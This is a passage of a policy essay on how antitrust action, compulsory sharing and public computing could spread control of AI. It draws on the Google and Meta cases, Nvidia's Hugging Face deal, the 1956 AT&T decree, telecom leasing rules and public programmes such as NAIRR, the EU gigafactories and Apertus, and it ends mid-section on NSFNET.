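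To see what the test is for, suppose a company has 80 percent of a market and would have had 75 percent if it had obeyed the law. Its conduct did harm, but a breakup would mostly take away a position it had earned legally. The case for a breakup is much stronger if the company would have had only 30 percent. Judges do not calculate shares like this, and nobody can observe the market that would have existed, so the test favours the company whenever the history is complicated.

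Judge Amit Mehta applied the test to Google in September 2025. He had already found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying for exclusive distribution, for example as the default search engine on phones. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and perhaps the Android operating system later. Mehta refused because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restrictions. Instead, he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data and results with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement.

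MLex quotes Mehta's explanation that "GenAI changed the course of this case." The government had sued in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. By the time of the ruling, people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and the chatbot companies had the money to compete. Mehta treated this as a reason to be cautious about remaking the market himself. His argument is reasonable for search, but Google is also one of the strongest AI developers, and an AI company could defend itself with the same reasoning. The lead in AI changes every few months, so the company could nearly always point to a new competitor.

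The advertising technology case seemed to offer stronger grounds for a breakup. Google runs DFP, a tool that websites use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for that space. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together. The Department of Justice argued in a brief that Mehta's ruling did not prevent a sale of AdX, because Chrome, unlike AdX, had not been a monopoly or part of the illegal conduct.

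Brinkema refused anyway in September 2026, calling structural relief "neither realistic nor needed". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, she reasoned that Google's position owed much to lawful causes, including its investment, the advertisers it attracted through search, and acquisitions that regulators had cleared. She also reasoned that the government had not identified a viable buyer for AdX, which depends on Google infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code. Moving software on that scale had taken five to eight years, while Google could carry out the behavioural remedies within 15 months. She accepted that the case for a breakup was "arguably closer" than in the search case, because Google had illegally acquired its monopolies as well as maintained them.

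Her remedies require Google to let rival tools receive live bids from AdX on the same terms as its own, let websites take their data elsewhere, and record why each winning advertisement won. A monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years. The government's expert expected that ending one of Google's pricing rules would reduce its exchange fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent. The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief", but PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) points out that Google still owns the auction.

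### The critics' reply

Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, interviewed two critics of the rulings who disagree about who is to blame. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, thinks the judges lost their nerve after strong findings against Google, although he counts the cases as a success overall because they discouraged the company from further takeovers. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University puts more of the blame on the government, which had no engineers to answer Google's claim that separation was nearly impossible. He notes that Google also advertises its AI's skill at rewriting software.

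Kshirsagar's explanation fits the ad tech decision better. Stronger engineering evidence might have addressed the lack of a buyer and the long migration. But it would not have met the causation test, because Google would still have had the lawful advantages that Brinkema identified.

The government's deeper objection was that Google could formally comply with a conduct rule while adjusting its algorithms in ways outsiders would struggle to notice. Brinkema thought this reflected distrust and an unrealistic wish for certainty. She expected the threat of contempt proceedings and private lawsuits to keep Google compliant. The trial date for one of those lawsuits, by the publishers Gannett and the Daily Mail, has already moved from April to October 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Google Gets Gannett, Daily Mail Ad Tech Trial Delayed*).

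Conduct remedies have also been slow. At a hearing in October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, Mehta was worried that Google's rivals were still waiting for the data and search results he had ordered it to provide (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). A technical committee has since advised that Google can supply results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on search results it is given. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) describes this as support for the AI companies, but a chatbot developer would probably want the results for grounding.

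### Appeals, and the case against Meta

Neither Google case is over. The D.C. Circuit will hear the search appeal in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. The states that sued want a ban on payments for default placement, because Google can fund them from profits it made illegally. In the ad tech case, the two sides were still working out the terms of a final judgment in mid-November 2026, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports, and Google intends to appeal.

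The D.C. Circuit will also hear the government's appeal against Meta in January. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2020 to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the case, and he found that it did not, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube for users.

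Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has lost all three of its attempts to break up a large technology company. The losses do not all have the same cause, since the FTC lost before the court could consider any remedy. ITIF, a think tank that opposes such breakups, seems to have predicted the outcomes best. Its *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025) said that Mehta's reasoning would make a breakup of Google's advertising business or of Meta unlikely even if the government proved its case.

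Amazon and Apple still face trials, but these concern Amazon's online store and Apple's phones. A California law against monopolization will give enforcers another basis for suing when it takes effect in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A court-ordered breakup in the AI market is therefore years away at best. The government would first have to show that a company has an illegal monopoly, and Nvidia is a more plausible target than any model developer.

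### What the European Union could still do

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025 and has said that a sale may be necessary to end the conflict of interest. Under EU law, it can order a sale only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, observes that Brinkema's decision makes ordering a sale harder. Brinkema thought the technology was too integrated to divide, and the Commission would have to explain how Google could divide it for Europe alone.

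The Commission has a second route in the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms. If a company breaks those rules at least three times in eight years, the Commission can impose structural remedies or temporarily ban it from certain acquisitions. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to apply the Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Applying it could eventually affect who controls AI compute, but the early steps would be rules on conduct.

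### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Enforcers have an easier task under merger law because they can act on a prediction. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets a US court block a purchase if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", without proof that the buyer has already broken the law. Companies normally notify the government of a large deal and wait before completing it. Officials can ask for more documents, negotiate conditions or go to court.

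Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, for $40 billion. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it about two months later. Because the deal never closed, no court had to break up a working company, and rivals did not have to license Arm's designs from Nvidia.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models. According to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia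 expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

If Nvidia owned the site, it could feature models that run best on its own chips more prominently, or provide poorer support for chips from AMD and Google. It would also see early which models developers were choosing. This matters because smaller companies rely mainly on open-weight models to stay close to the frontier. But anyone can copy the models to another site, and Nvidia has a reason to keep this one popular, since people who run open models need chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promised the site would stay open to rival chips and clouds and would not require Nvidia's own. But without a binding commitment, the company could later change the policy.

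Blocking the purchase would keep Hugging Face independent but would not reduce Nvidia's share of the chip market. The department's broader investigation, which covers Nvidia's investments, its sales practices and any pressure on customers, might do more. Investigators have also asked whether customers who bought Nvidia's networking equipment and Groq processors got larger allocations of its scarce AI chips, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Nvidia obtained the Groq technology in 2025 by licensing it and hiring the startup's engineers. Such a deal can have much the same effect as a takeover, but it can more easily escape merger review because the other company still exists. Competition authorities in at least five other jurisdictions have also looked into Nvidia, but Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, found that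 those efforts had largely stalled.

A decision to allow the Hugging Face deal could be difficult to undo. Regulators approved Google's 2008 purchase of DoubleClick, which became the core of its advertising business. Eighteen years later, Brinkema counted acquisitions that regulators had cleared among the lawful reasons for Google's position, which weighed against breaking up the company.

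## Would forcing leading companies to share technology or access spread control?

Instead of breaking up a company, a government can make it share something its rivals need. The government then doesn't have to find a buyer, which was one of the obstacles to selling Google's ad exchange. But the company keeps its assets and still gains if its rivals fail.

There are four main kinds of sharing. Compulsory licensing lets others use a company's patents or technology on set terms. A duty to serve makes a company sell access to something it still runs, such as a data centre or a model, on the same terms its own divisions get. Data sharing gives rivals some of the records a company collects from its users. It often comes with interoperability rules, which make competing products work together so that customers can switch. A developer can also publish a model's weights, as some already do.

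| What the company shares | What a newcomer could do | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, under licence | Build on the leader's inventions without fear of a lawsuit | Chips, customers and unpatented know-how |
| Access to chips or models | Train a model on rented chips, or sell products that use the leader's model | A say over the supplier's next chips or models |
| User data | Learn from what the leader's users asked for and liked | The compute to train on that data |
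| Model weights | Run and adapt the model for as long as it likes | The training data, methods and compute behind the next model |

All four take some decisions away from the owner, so they are at least partly structural under the four-question test. A duty to serve goes furthest, because it gives a regulator binding authority over who gets an input and at what price.

### The 1956 AT&T decree

The best-studied case of compulsory licensing began as an attempt to break up AT&T. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued the company for monopolizing telephone equipment. AT&T's local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which made over 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through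 competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable rates.

Of the remedies proposed for AT&T, only the patent licensing survived. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Department of Defense, which relied on AT&T's Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company together. The Attorney General asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in mid-1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Investors seem to have been pleased with the negotiations, as AT&T's shares rose in early 1954 by about 11 percent relative to those of other large companies.

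The decree of 24 January 1956 made AT&T license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, free of charge. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but had to license them to anyone who applied. The decree also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications.

AT&T apparently softened the decree's effect by delaying its patents. It could still charge royalties on any patent issued after the decree, and from early 1955 its pending patents took unusually long to be issued. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the exclusive supplier to AT&T's local companies.

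### What inventors did with the free patents

Watzinger, Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer measured the decree's effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's. They matched 4,533 of AT&T's patents with 70,180 from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, the average AT&T patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 percent more than the 0.115 it would have received without the decree.

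After the decree, start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations of AT&T's patents by 32 percent, and larger or older companies by only 6 percent. A general boom in electronics probably doesn't explain the result, because four companies that already had patent-sharing agreements with AT&T did not cite its patents any more than before. According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the extra patents were worth up to $5.8 billion. That is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without the decree.

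Almost none of the increase was in telephone equipment, although about 42 percent of the patents were mainly useful there. Rivals could now legally make telephones with AT&T's technology but had almost nobody to sell them to, because AT&T's local companies bought only from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In the later journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

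By contrast, Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting did rise in telecommunications itself after the 1984 breakup. The comparison is rough, because the two episodes are almost thirty years apart and the studies measured different things, but it suggests that licences help newcomers mainly in markets where the licensor does not control the customers.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for the first five years. Watzinger and colleagues found that patent applications rose by about 25 percent in fields where AT&T had to license a patent, compared with similar fields where it did not. But the gap began in 1953, a year before AT&T offered the licences, so part of the gap may have another cause.

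An AI company might also react differently from AT&T. Most of the new inventors worked in industries that the decree barred AT&T from entering, while an AI developer can copy a successful product that a customer has built on its model. AT&T's regulators also let it earn a set return on its investments, so it had little reason to cut research, but AI companies have no guaranteed return.

Patents also matter less in AI. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most language models, and its competitors have used it freely. Competitors mainly lack what other companies keep secret, such as training methods and the weights of closed models. A licensing order would have to cover those to make much difference.

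### Leasing the telephone network

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed a duty to serve by making local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors at prices based on cost. These companies owned the wires into people's homes, and newcomers could not afford to lay their own everywhere. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first listed seven parts that had to be leased, including the line to the home and the switches that route calls. A competitor could lease them all together and sell telephone service without owning a network.

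The FCC told state regulators to base the rent on what each part would cost in an efficient network with current technology, even if the owner had paid more. Suppose a line cost $1,200 to install, a new one would cost $800, and the owner needs 15 percent of its investment each year to cover its costs and a fair profit. Rent based on the original cost would be $15 a month, but the FCC's method gives $10. The owners argued that they would lose money and have less reason to invest. Their competitors replied that newcomers should not have to pay for a former monopoly's inefficiency.

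The owners went to court at once. In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to choose a pricing method, but told it to reconsider which parts competitors needed. Congress had required the FCC to consider whether a newcomer would be "impaired" without access, and the Court thought the agency had applied this test too loosely. The Court upheld the pricing method itself in 2002. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the rules that made the owners lease switches to competitors serving households. The FCC then dropped that requirement and gave competitors until March 2006 to move their existing customers to other arrangements.

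Competitors' share of local lines grew from about 4 percent at the end of 1999 to almost a fifth by 2005, according to FCC counts, and most of those lines used leased parts. But many of these competitors did not last. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, which sold broadband over leased lines, all went bankrupt in 2001, partly because investors had stopped funding telecommunications companies after the dot-com crash. The largest users of the full leased network were the long-distance companies AT&T and MCI. AT&T stopped seeking new household customers in 2004, after the appeals court's ruling, and within two years two of the regional telephone companies had bought AT&T and MCI.

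Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) sums up the thirty years since the Act with the words "scale won", but still recommends a similar approach for AI, in which an expert agency would make compute, models and distribution available on fair and equal terms. The agency would then deal with safety audits, civil rights and other harms. Brookings argues that access must come first because nobody can audit a system they cannot test. Auditors do need access, but they could get it without a rule that also gives it to competitors.

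The Act's history suggests that a duty to serve can bring in new companies quickly, and that they may disappear when the duty ends. If an AI law caused eight years of litigation, several generations of chips and models would become obsolete before companies knew what they had to share.

Chips would also be harder to share than telephone lines. The line to a house has no better use once the household chooses a competitor, but a cloud company that rents a chip to a rival can't use that chip for its own research. If the regulated price is below the market price, developers will want more chips than are available, and the regulator will have to decide who gets them. The regulator would then have considerable power over AI development, even though the cloud companies would still own the data centres.

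### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a program that lets developers write software with AI models from several companies. In June 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, the owner of xAI, agreed to buy the startup behind it for $60 billion in shares. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a strong coding tool to compete with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and others, and was already training a model with the startup. Shah and Kalia (2026) report that the purchase closed in August.

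On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and said that Cursor would get no future models. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

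OpenAI also stood to gain commercially, because Cursor competes with Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as turning access to models into a competitive tool. Developers with their own OpenAI accounts could still have used OpenAI's existing models in Cursor, so the refusal would have been only partial.

OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended access on the day of the deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the product, now called Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. In return, OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses OpenAI's models and their outputs.

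Neither company has explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope OpenAI will rent its data centres, as Anthropic does. If these guesses are right, SpaceX's size helped it negotiate, because a small startup would have had much less to offer.

American law would probably not have forced OpenAI to supply Cursor. Companies can usually choose their customers, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court refused to turn the telephone companies' leasing duties into a general antitrust duty to help rivals. A narrow exception covers a monopolist that gives up a profitable arrangement to harm a rival, but OpenAI has strong competitors.

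A new duty to serve would have had to address OpenAI's stated reason for leaving. The duty would be weak if a supplier could refuse any customer it distrusted. But if it could never refuse, a rival could ignore the supplier's terms, for instance by using a model's answers to train a competing one. A regulator could require evidence of a violation and let an independent body decide whether the supplier can refuse. Even then, the duty in this case would have benefited one of the most valuable companies in America, with a frontier developer of its own. To spread control, the rule would need to favour smaller customers or those with no good alternative.

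### What the Digital Markets Act could require

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" for a particular service. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that falls short of these thresholds.

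The Act covers cloud computing, but Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services do not meet its user thresholds. The Act's way of counting users suits them poorly because they sell to businesses. The Commission therefore has to investigate before it can designate them. It began those investigations in November 2025 and aims to finish in about a year. It also began a broader inquiry, due to take about 18 months, into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. A newly designated company has six months to comply, so if the Commission designates them on schedule, the duties would start to apply around the middle of 2027.

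If the Commission designates Amazon and Microsoft, they will have to let customers take their data elsewhere, make it reasonably easy to end a contract, and stop using business customers' confidential data to compete with those customers. This would protect an AI developer that rents from either company and wants to leave. But the Act's rule on fair and equal access terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. It would not make a cloud company rent scarce chips to a rival on the terms its own model team gets, unless the Commission extended the rules after its broader inquiry.

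AI models are not on the Act's list of services. The Act can still cover an AI product that counts as a listed service, such as a search engine or a virtual assistant, or one that depends on a gatekeeper's operating system. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to spell out two of Google's duties: giving rival AI services the same access to Android features that Google's Gemini has, and sharing search data with competing search engines. The Commission is considering whether chatbot companies qualify for that data. These duties could help newcomers reach users and improve their products, though most would still need someone else's data centre.

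### Can data sharing work where a breakup fails?

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* favors data sharing over a breakup because of how it models learning from users. In the model, a company's stock of useful data, D, changes at the rate ηQ − μD, where Q is how much customers use its AI, η is how efficiently the company turns that use into training data, and μ is how quickly the data goes out of date. The threshold for monopoly is an η/μ ratio of about 1.5.

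A breakup would not change that ratio. A sharing order would give rivals some of the benefit of the leader's data, which the paper treats as a reduction in the leader's η. If the ratio then fell below the threshold, the market could support several companies.

The reasoning is plausible, but the simulations do not test it, because none of them includes a breakup or a sharing order. The paper infers each policy's effect from runs with different values of η/μ, and it includes no measurement of the real ratio. Its standard value of 1.2 was chosen to be below the threshold. At that value, companies with unequal starting positions become more equal over time, so the pieces of a broken-up company would have no particular tendency to recombine.

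The paper's formula does not support the threshold of 1.5 either. The formula predicts monopoly when

(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ

Here θ is how sensitive customers are to quality, N is the number of companies, γ measures returns to scale, α is the share of compute in producing a model, and δ is the penalty for falling behind. In a steady state, D equals ηQ/μ, so the first term is always 1 and the ratio η/μ has no effect. With the paper's values, the left side is 2.5 × 0.75 × 1.3 × 0.65, or about 1.58, and δ is 0.6. The formula therefore predicts monopoly even in the standard case, where the simulations produce stable competition.

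The model also leaves out the most important inequality in the real market, because its four developers start with equal capabilities and face the same limit on computing capacity. In another of its simulations, one company permanently invests 50 percent more and takes nearly the whole market within five years, even though the data feedback is no stronger. Data sharing would do little to reduce a lead that came from higher spending.

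Sharing may still be worth trying where user data matters a lot, as it does in search. Once competitors have had Google's data for a while, the order against Google should provide better evidence than the model. For chatbots, the data would include people's private conversations, and removing the personal details could make the data much less useful for training.

### Open weights and the next model

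Open weights protect users from the kind of threat Cursor faced. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, changes its terms or goes out of business. It can also adapt the model to its own needs. Competing hosts can offer the same model, which keeps prices down. But the developer can't recall the model if people misuse it.

Running the model still takes chips. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes nine H100s just to store the model. A hospital or a university could afford that, or rent the capacity from a cloud company.

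Training the next model is far more expensive than using one whose weights have been released. Weights are the result of training and do not contain instructions for repeating it, whereas a patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The developer can keep the training data, the code and the lessons of failed experiments secret. It also decides what the next model will be good at, when to release it, and whether to publish its weights. A licence can also restrict who uses the current model. Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

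Open weights make it easier to become a developer, because a newcomer can study and improve a published model for much less than the cost of training one from scratch. But to overtake the leaders, a newcomer will eventually need about as much compute as they have, and hyperscalers own most of the compute at that scale.

A government could make developers publish the weights of their closed models after a delay. Open models are only about four months behind the frontier, so a one-year delay would give newcomers little they do not already have. A delay of one or two months would give them more, but developers would lose much of the time they have to earn back the cost of a new model, so they might build fewer. The one-year rule would be more useful as insurance, because the companies that publish open models today could stop at any time.

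## Can public computing and public laboratories become a real alternative?

A government could supply the chips that newcomers lack, or it could train models itself. Either would be a public option, a publicly owned service that competes with private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that private companies can't raise prices much if their customers can switch to the public service, and that the public service has to be good enough to keep its customers.

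### What a public option would consist of

A complete public option in AI would need compute, data, staff, a model and a rule for who may use them. Switzerland has come close with Apertus, a language model that two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The centre's Alps computer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, leaving out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages. They published the weights, training code and methods for rebuilding the data, and businesses can use the model too.

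Apertus is well short of the frontier. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), its training took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, took about three times as many.

Most other public programmes give researchers free or cheap computer time. This lets more people study AI, but each project gets a small amount of compute for a limited period, and companies still decide what the most capable models can do. A public developer would gain power at the frontier only if it trained its own frontier models.

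Access rules for public compute also matter, because whoever allocates scarce chips decides which projects go ahead. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, non-profits and government would own and run as a cooperative.

### The main programmes in late 2026

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | $35 million over five years for its operations centre | Varies, as partners contribute them | Becoming permanent after a pilot |
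| California's CalCompute | None yet | None | Planning report due 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI factories | About €2 billion for the first 13 | About 57,000 in the wider EU supercomputer programme, including some on order in January 2026 | 19 under way |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | 75,000 to 100,000 per site | Accepting bids |
| UK AI Research Resource | £225 million for its largest computer | 5,448 in that computer | Open to researchers since 2025 |
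| Switzerland's Apertus | About CHF 20 million for the research programme, plus time on Alps | More than 10,000 in Alps | Model released in 2025 |

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the US resource, NAIRR, as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with computers, data and models that public bodies and companies provide. NSF reports over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The new operations centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The centre will not develop models. In 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years.

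CalCompute would be a public cloud that California owns. The state's 2025 AI safety law calls for it, but the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, takes effect only when the legislature provides money. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left the project out of this year's budget, so an independent group organised the planning consortium itself, with the state's approval. A non-profit also called CalCompute has asked for donations to fund research for the planning report.

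In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended going ahead with a publicly owned CalCompute. It proposed adding a surcharge to the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. Researchers could then use the public computers to test advanced models and look for security risks. This would help the public check what companies build even if California never trained a model.

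California's colleges want alternatives too, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to build an AI network on open-weight models, while the University of California has announced another deal to give students ChatGPT. A college that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can bargain harder with OpenAI, but it still depends on other organizations to release newer models.

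The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and small companies. Data Center Dynamics puts the funding for the first seven at €1.5 billion, and Evertiq's *Second wave of AI factories set to drive EU-wide innovation* (2025) reports €485 million for the next six. The supercomputers belong to the EuroHPC programme, which had 30,324 graphics processors in operation in January 2026 and 27,104 on the way, according to Axner (2026). Most of the new ones are in Germany's JUPITER.

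The gigafactories would be much larger, but construction has not begun. Agence Europe reports that each site in the first of two funding categories must have at least 25,000 advanced processors initially and 75,000 later. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) instead gives 100,000 for every site. Companies will lead the projects and public bodies will buy computing time from them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). These guaranteed orders should make it easier to raise the other €20 billion or more from private investors. The gigafactories would therefore create new owners of compute, but many would be private. Spain's bid, for example, combines the national and Catalan governments with Banco Santander, Telefónica and two other companies.

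The UK's largest research computer for AI, Isambard-AI in Bristol, also uses Nvidia chips. The government wants to expand the UK's public AI computing resource, which includes Isambard-AI, to twenty times its 2025 capacity by 2030.

### How public budgets compare with OpenAI's

The entire €10 billion public contribution to the EU's gigafactories is worth $11.5 billion at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. That is 23 percent of the $50 billion OpenAI's president expected the company to spend on compute in 2026. The EU's own budget would provide half of the €10 billion, and member states would pay the rest. Most of the money would arrive after 2028. Only €1 billion of the EU budget's €5 billion share is available now, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting.

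NAIRR's operations centre will get $7 million a year, which does not cover the computers. OpenAI spends that much on compute in about 74 minutes, but comparing the two figures understates NAIRR's resources.

Comparing budgets also overstates the difference in research capacity, since OpenAI spends much of its money answering users' questions. Comparing chips partly avoids this problem. Even if each of EuroHPC's 57,428 processors were as fast as an H100, together they would equal less than 6 percent of the million or more H100 equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

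The gigafactories might eventually have 700,000 chips, with 100,000 at each of seven sites. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, that would equal 1.75 million H100s, about as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But the sites are unlikely to open before 2028, and by the end of that year OpenAI would have the equivalent of 13.6 million H100s even if its compute only doubled each year. The European chips would also belong to as many as seven groups, each with many customers.

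### The Human Genome Project and Celera

In the 1990s a public research project stopped a private company from keeping control of valuable scientific data. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all human DNA over 15 years for about $3 billion. The US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, provided most of the funding. In 1996 its laboratories agreed to post new DNA sequences online within 24 hours.

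Craig Venter founded Celera in 1998 to sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million and sell access to the results. The publicly funded Human Genome Project responded by speeding up. The two sides announced rough drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

Celera could restrict access to a gene's sequence only until the public project sequenced the same gene and gave the data away. For about 1,700 genes this took up to two years. During that time academics could look at Celera's data but could not redistribute it, and companies had to pay to use it in products.

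The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of these temporary rights in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) by comparing Celera's genes with others and by following individual genes as they moved into the public domain. Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. By 2009, diagnostic tests existed for about 3 percent of Celera's genes and about 5 percent of the other genes that entered the public domain in 2001. Celera's genes still lagged years after the data became free, so a short period of exclusive control may have lasting effects.

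The public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first, which would make Celera's effect look larger than it was. Following the same gene over time reduces that problem. The study does not estimate how much longer the genome would have taken without competition from Celera. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), that gene patents had no measurable effect on follow-on research. The harm in Celera's case therefore seems to have come from restricting access to data. This makes the case more relevant to AI, where companies rely more on secrecy than on patents.

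The Human Genome Project had two advantages that a public AI laboratory would lack. It had about ten times the budget of its private rival, Celera, whereas AI companies have far more money than any public programme. It also had a fixed target, so the sequence it published remains useful. A public AI model that matched today's best would probably be out of date within a year.

### Public electricity

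Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River, partly by building dams that produced electricity. The TVA sold the power wholesale to towns and cooperatives, which resold it at rates the TVA set. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power to be a "yardstick" for judging what private companies charged. At the TVA's rates, a household that used 100 kilowatt-hours in a month would pay 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, when the national average was about 5.5 cents.

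Commonwealth & Southern, the holding company whose subsidiaries supplied much of the region, cut its rates soon afterwards. The lower prices encouraged households to use more electricity, which made up for some of the lost revenue. The TVA probably deserves part of the credit for these cuts, but prices were falling across the country, to an average of about 3.8 cents by 1940. The TVA's prices were also an unfair yardstick for private companies, because it paid no federal income tax and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. Even an efficient private company might have been unable to match them.

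The competition in Tennessee lasted only until 1939, when the TVA and local public utilities bought Commonwealth & Southern's main subsidiary there. Public suppliers then served most of the state without a private rival. The TVA still generates power in Tennessee, and Memphis's city utility delivers some of it to xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

Public money had a clearer effect on coverage. Only about 11 percent of American farms had electricity from a power line in 1935, because private companies expected to lose money on long lines with few customers. That year Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap loans, mostly to customer-owned cooperatives. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than 90 percent by the mid-1950s. Rising farm incomes helped, and some private companies built "spite lines" to take the best customers before a cooperative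 could reach them.

Public AI might do the most for people whom companies have little reason to serve. Apertus, for instance, was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of its training data was not in English.

### How NSFNET passed into private hands

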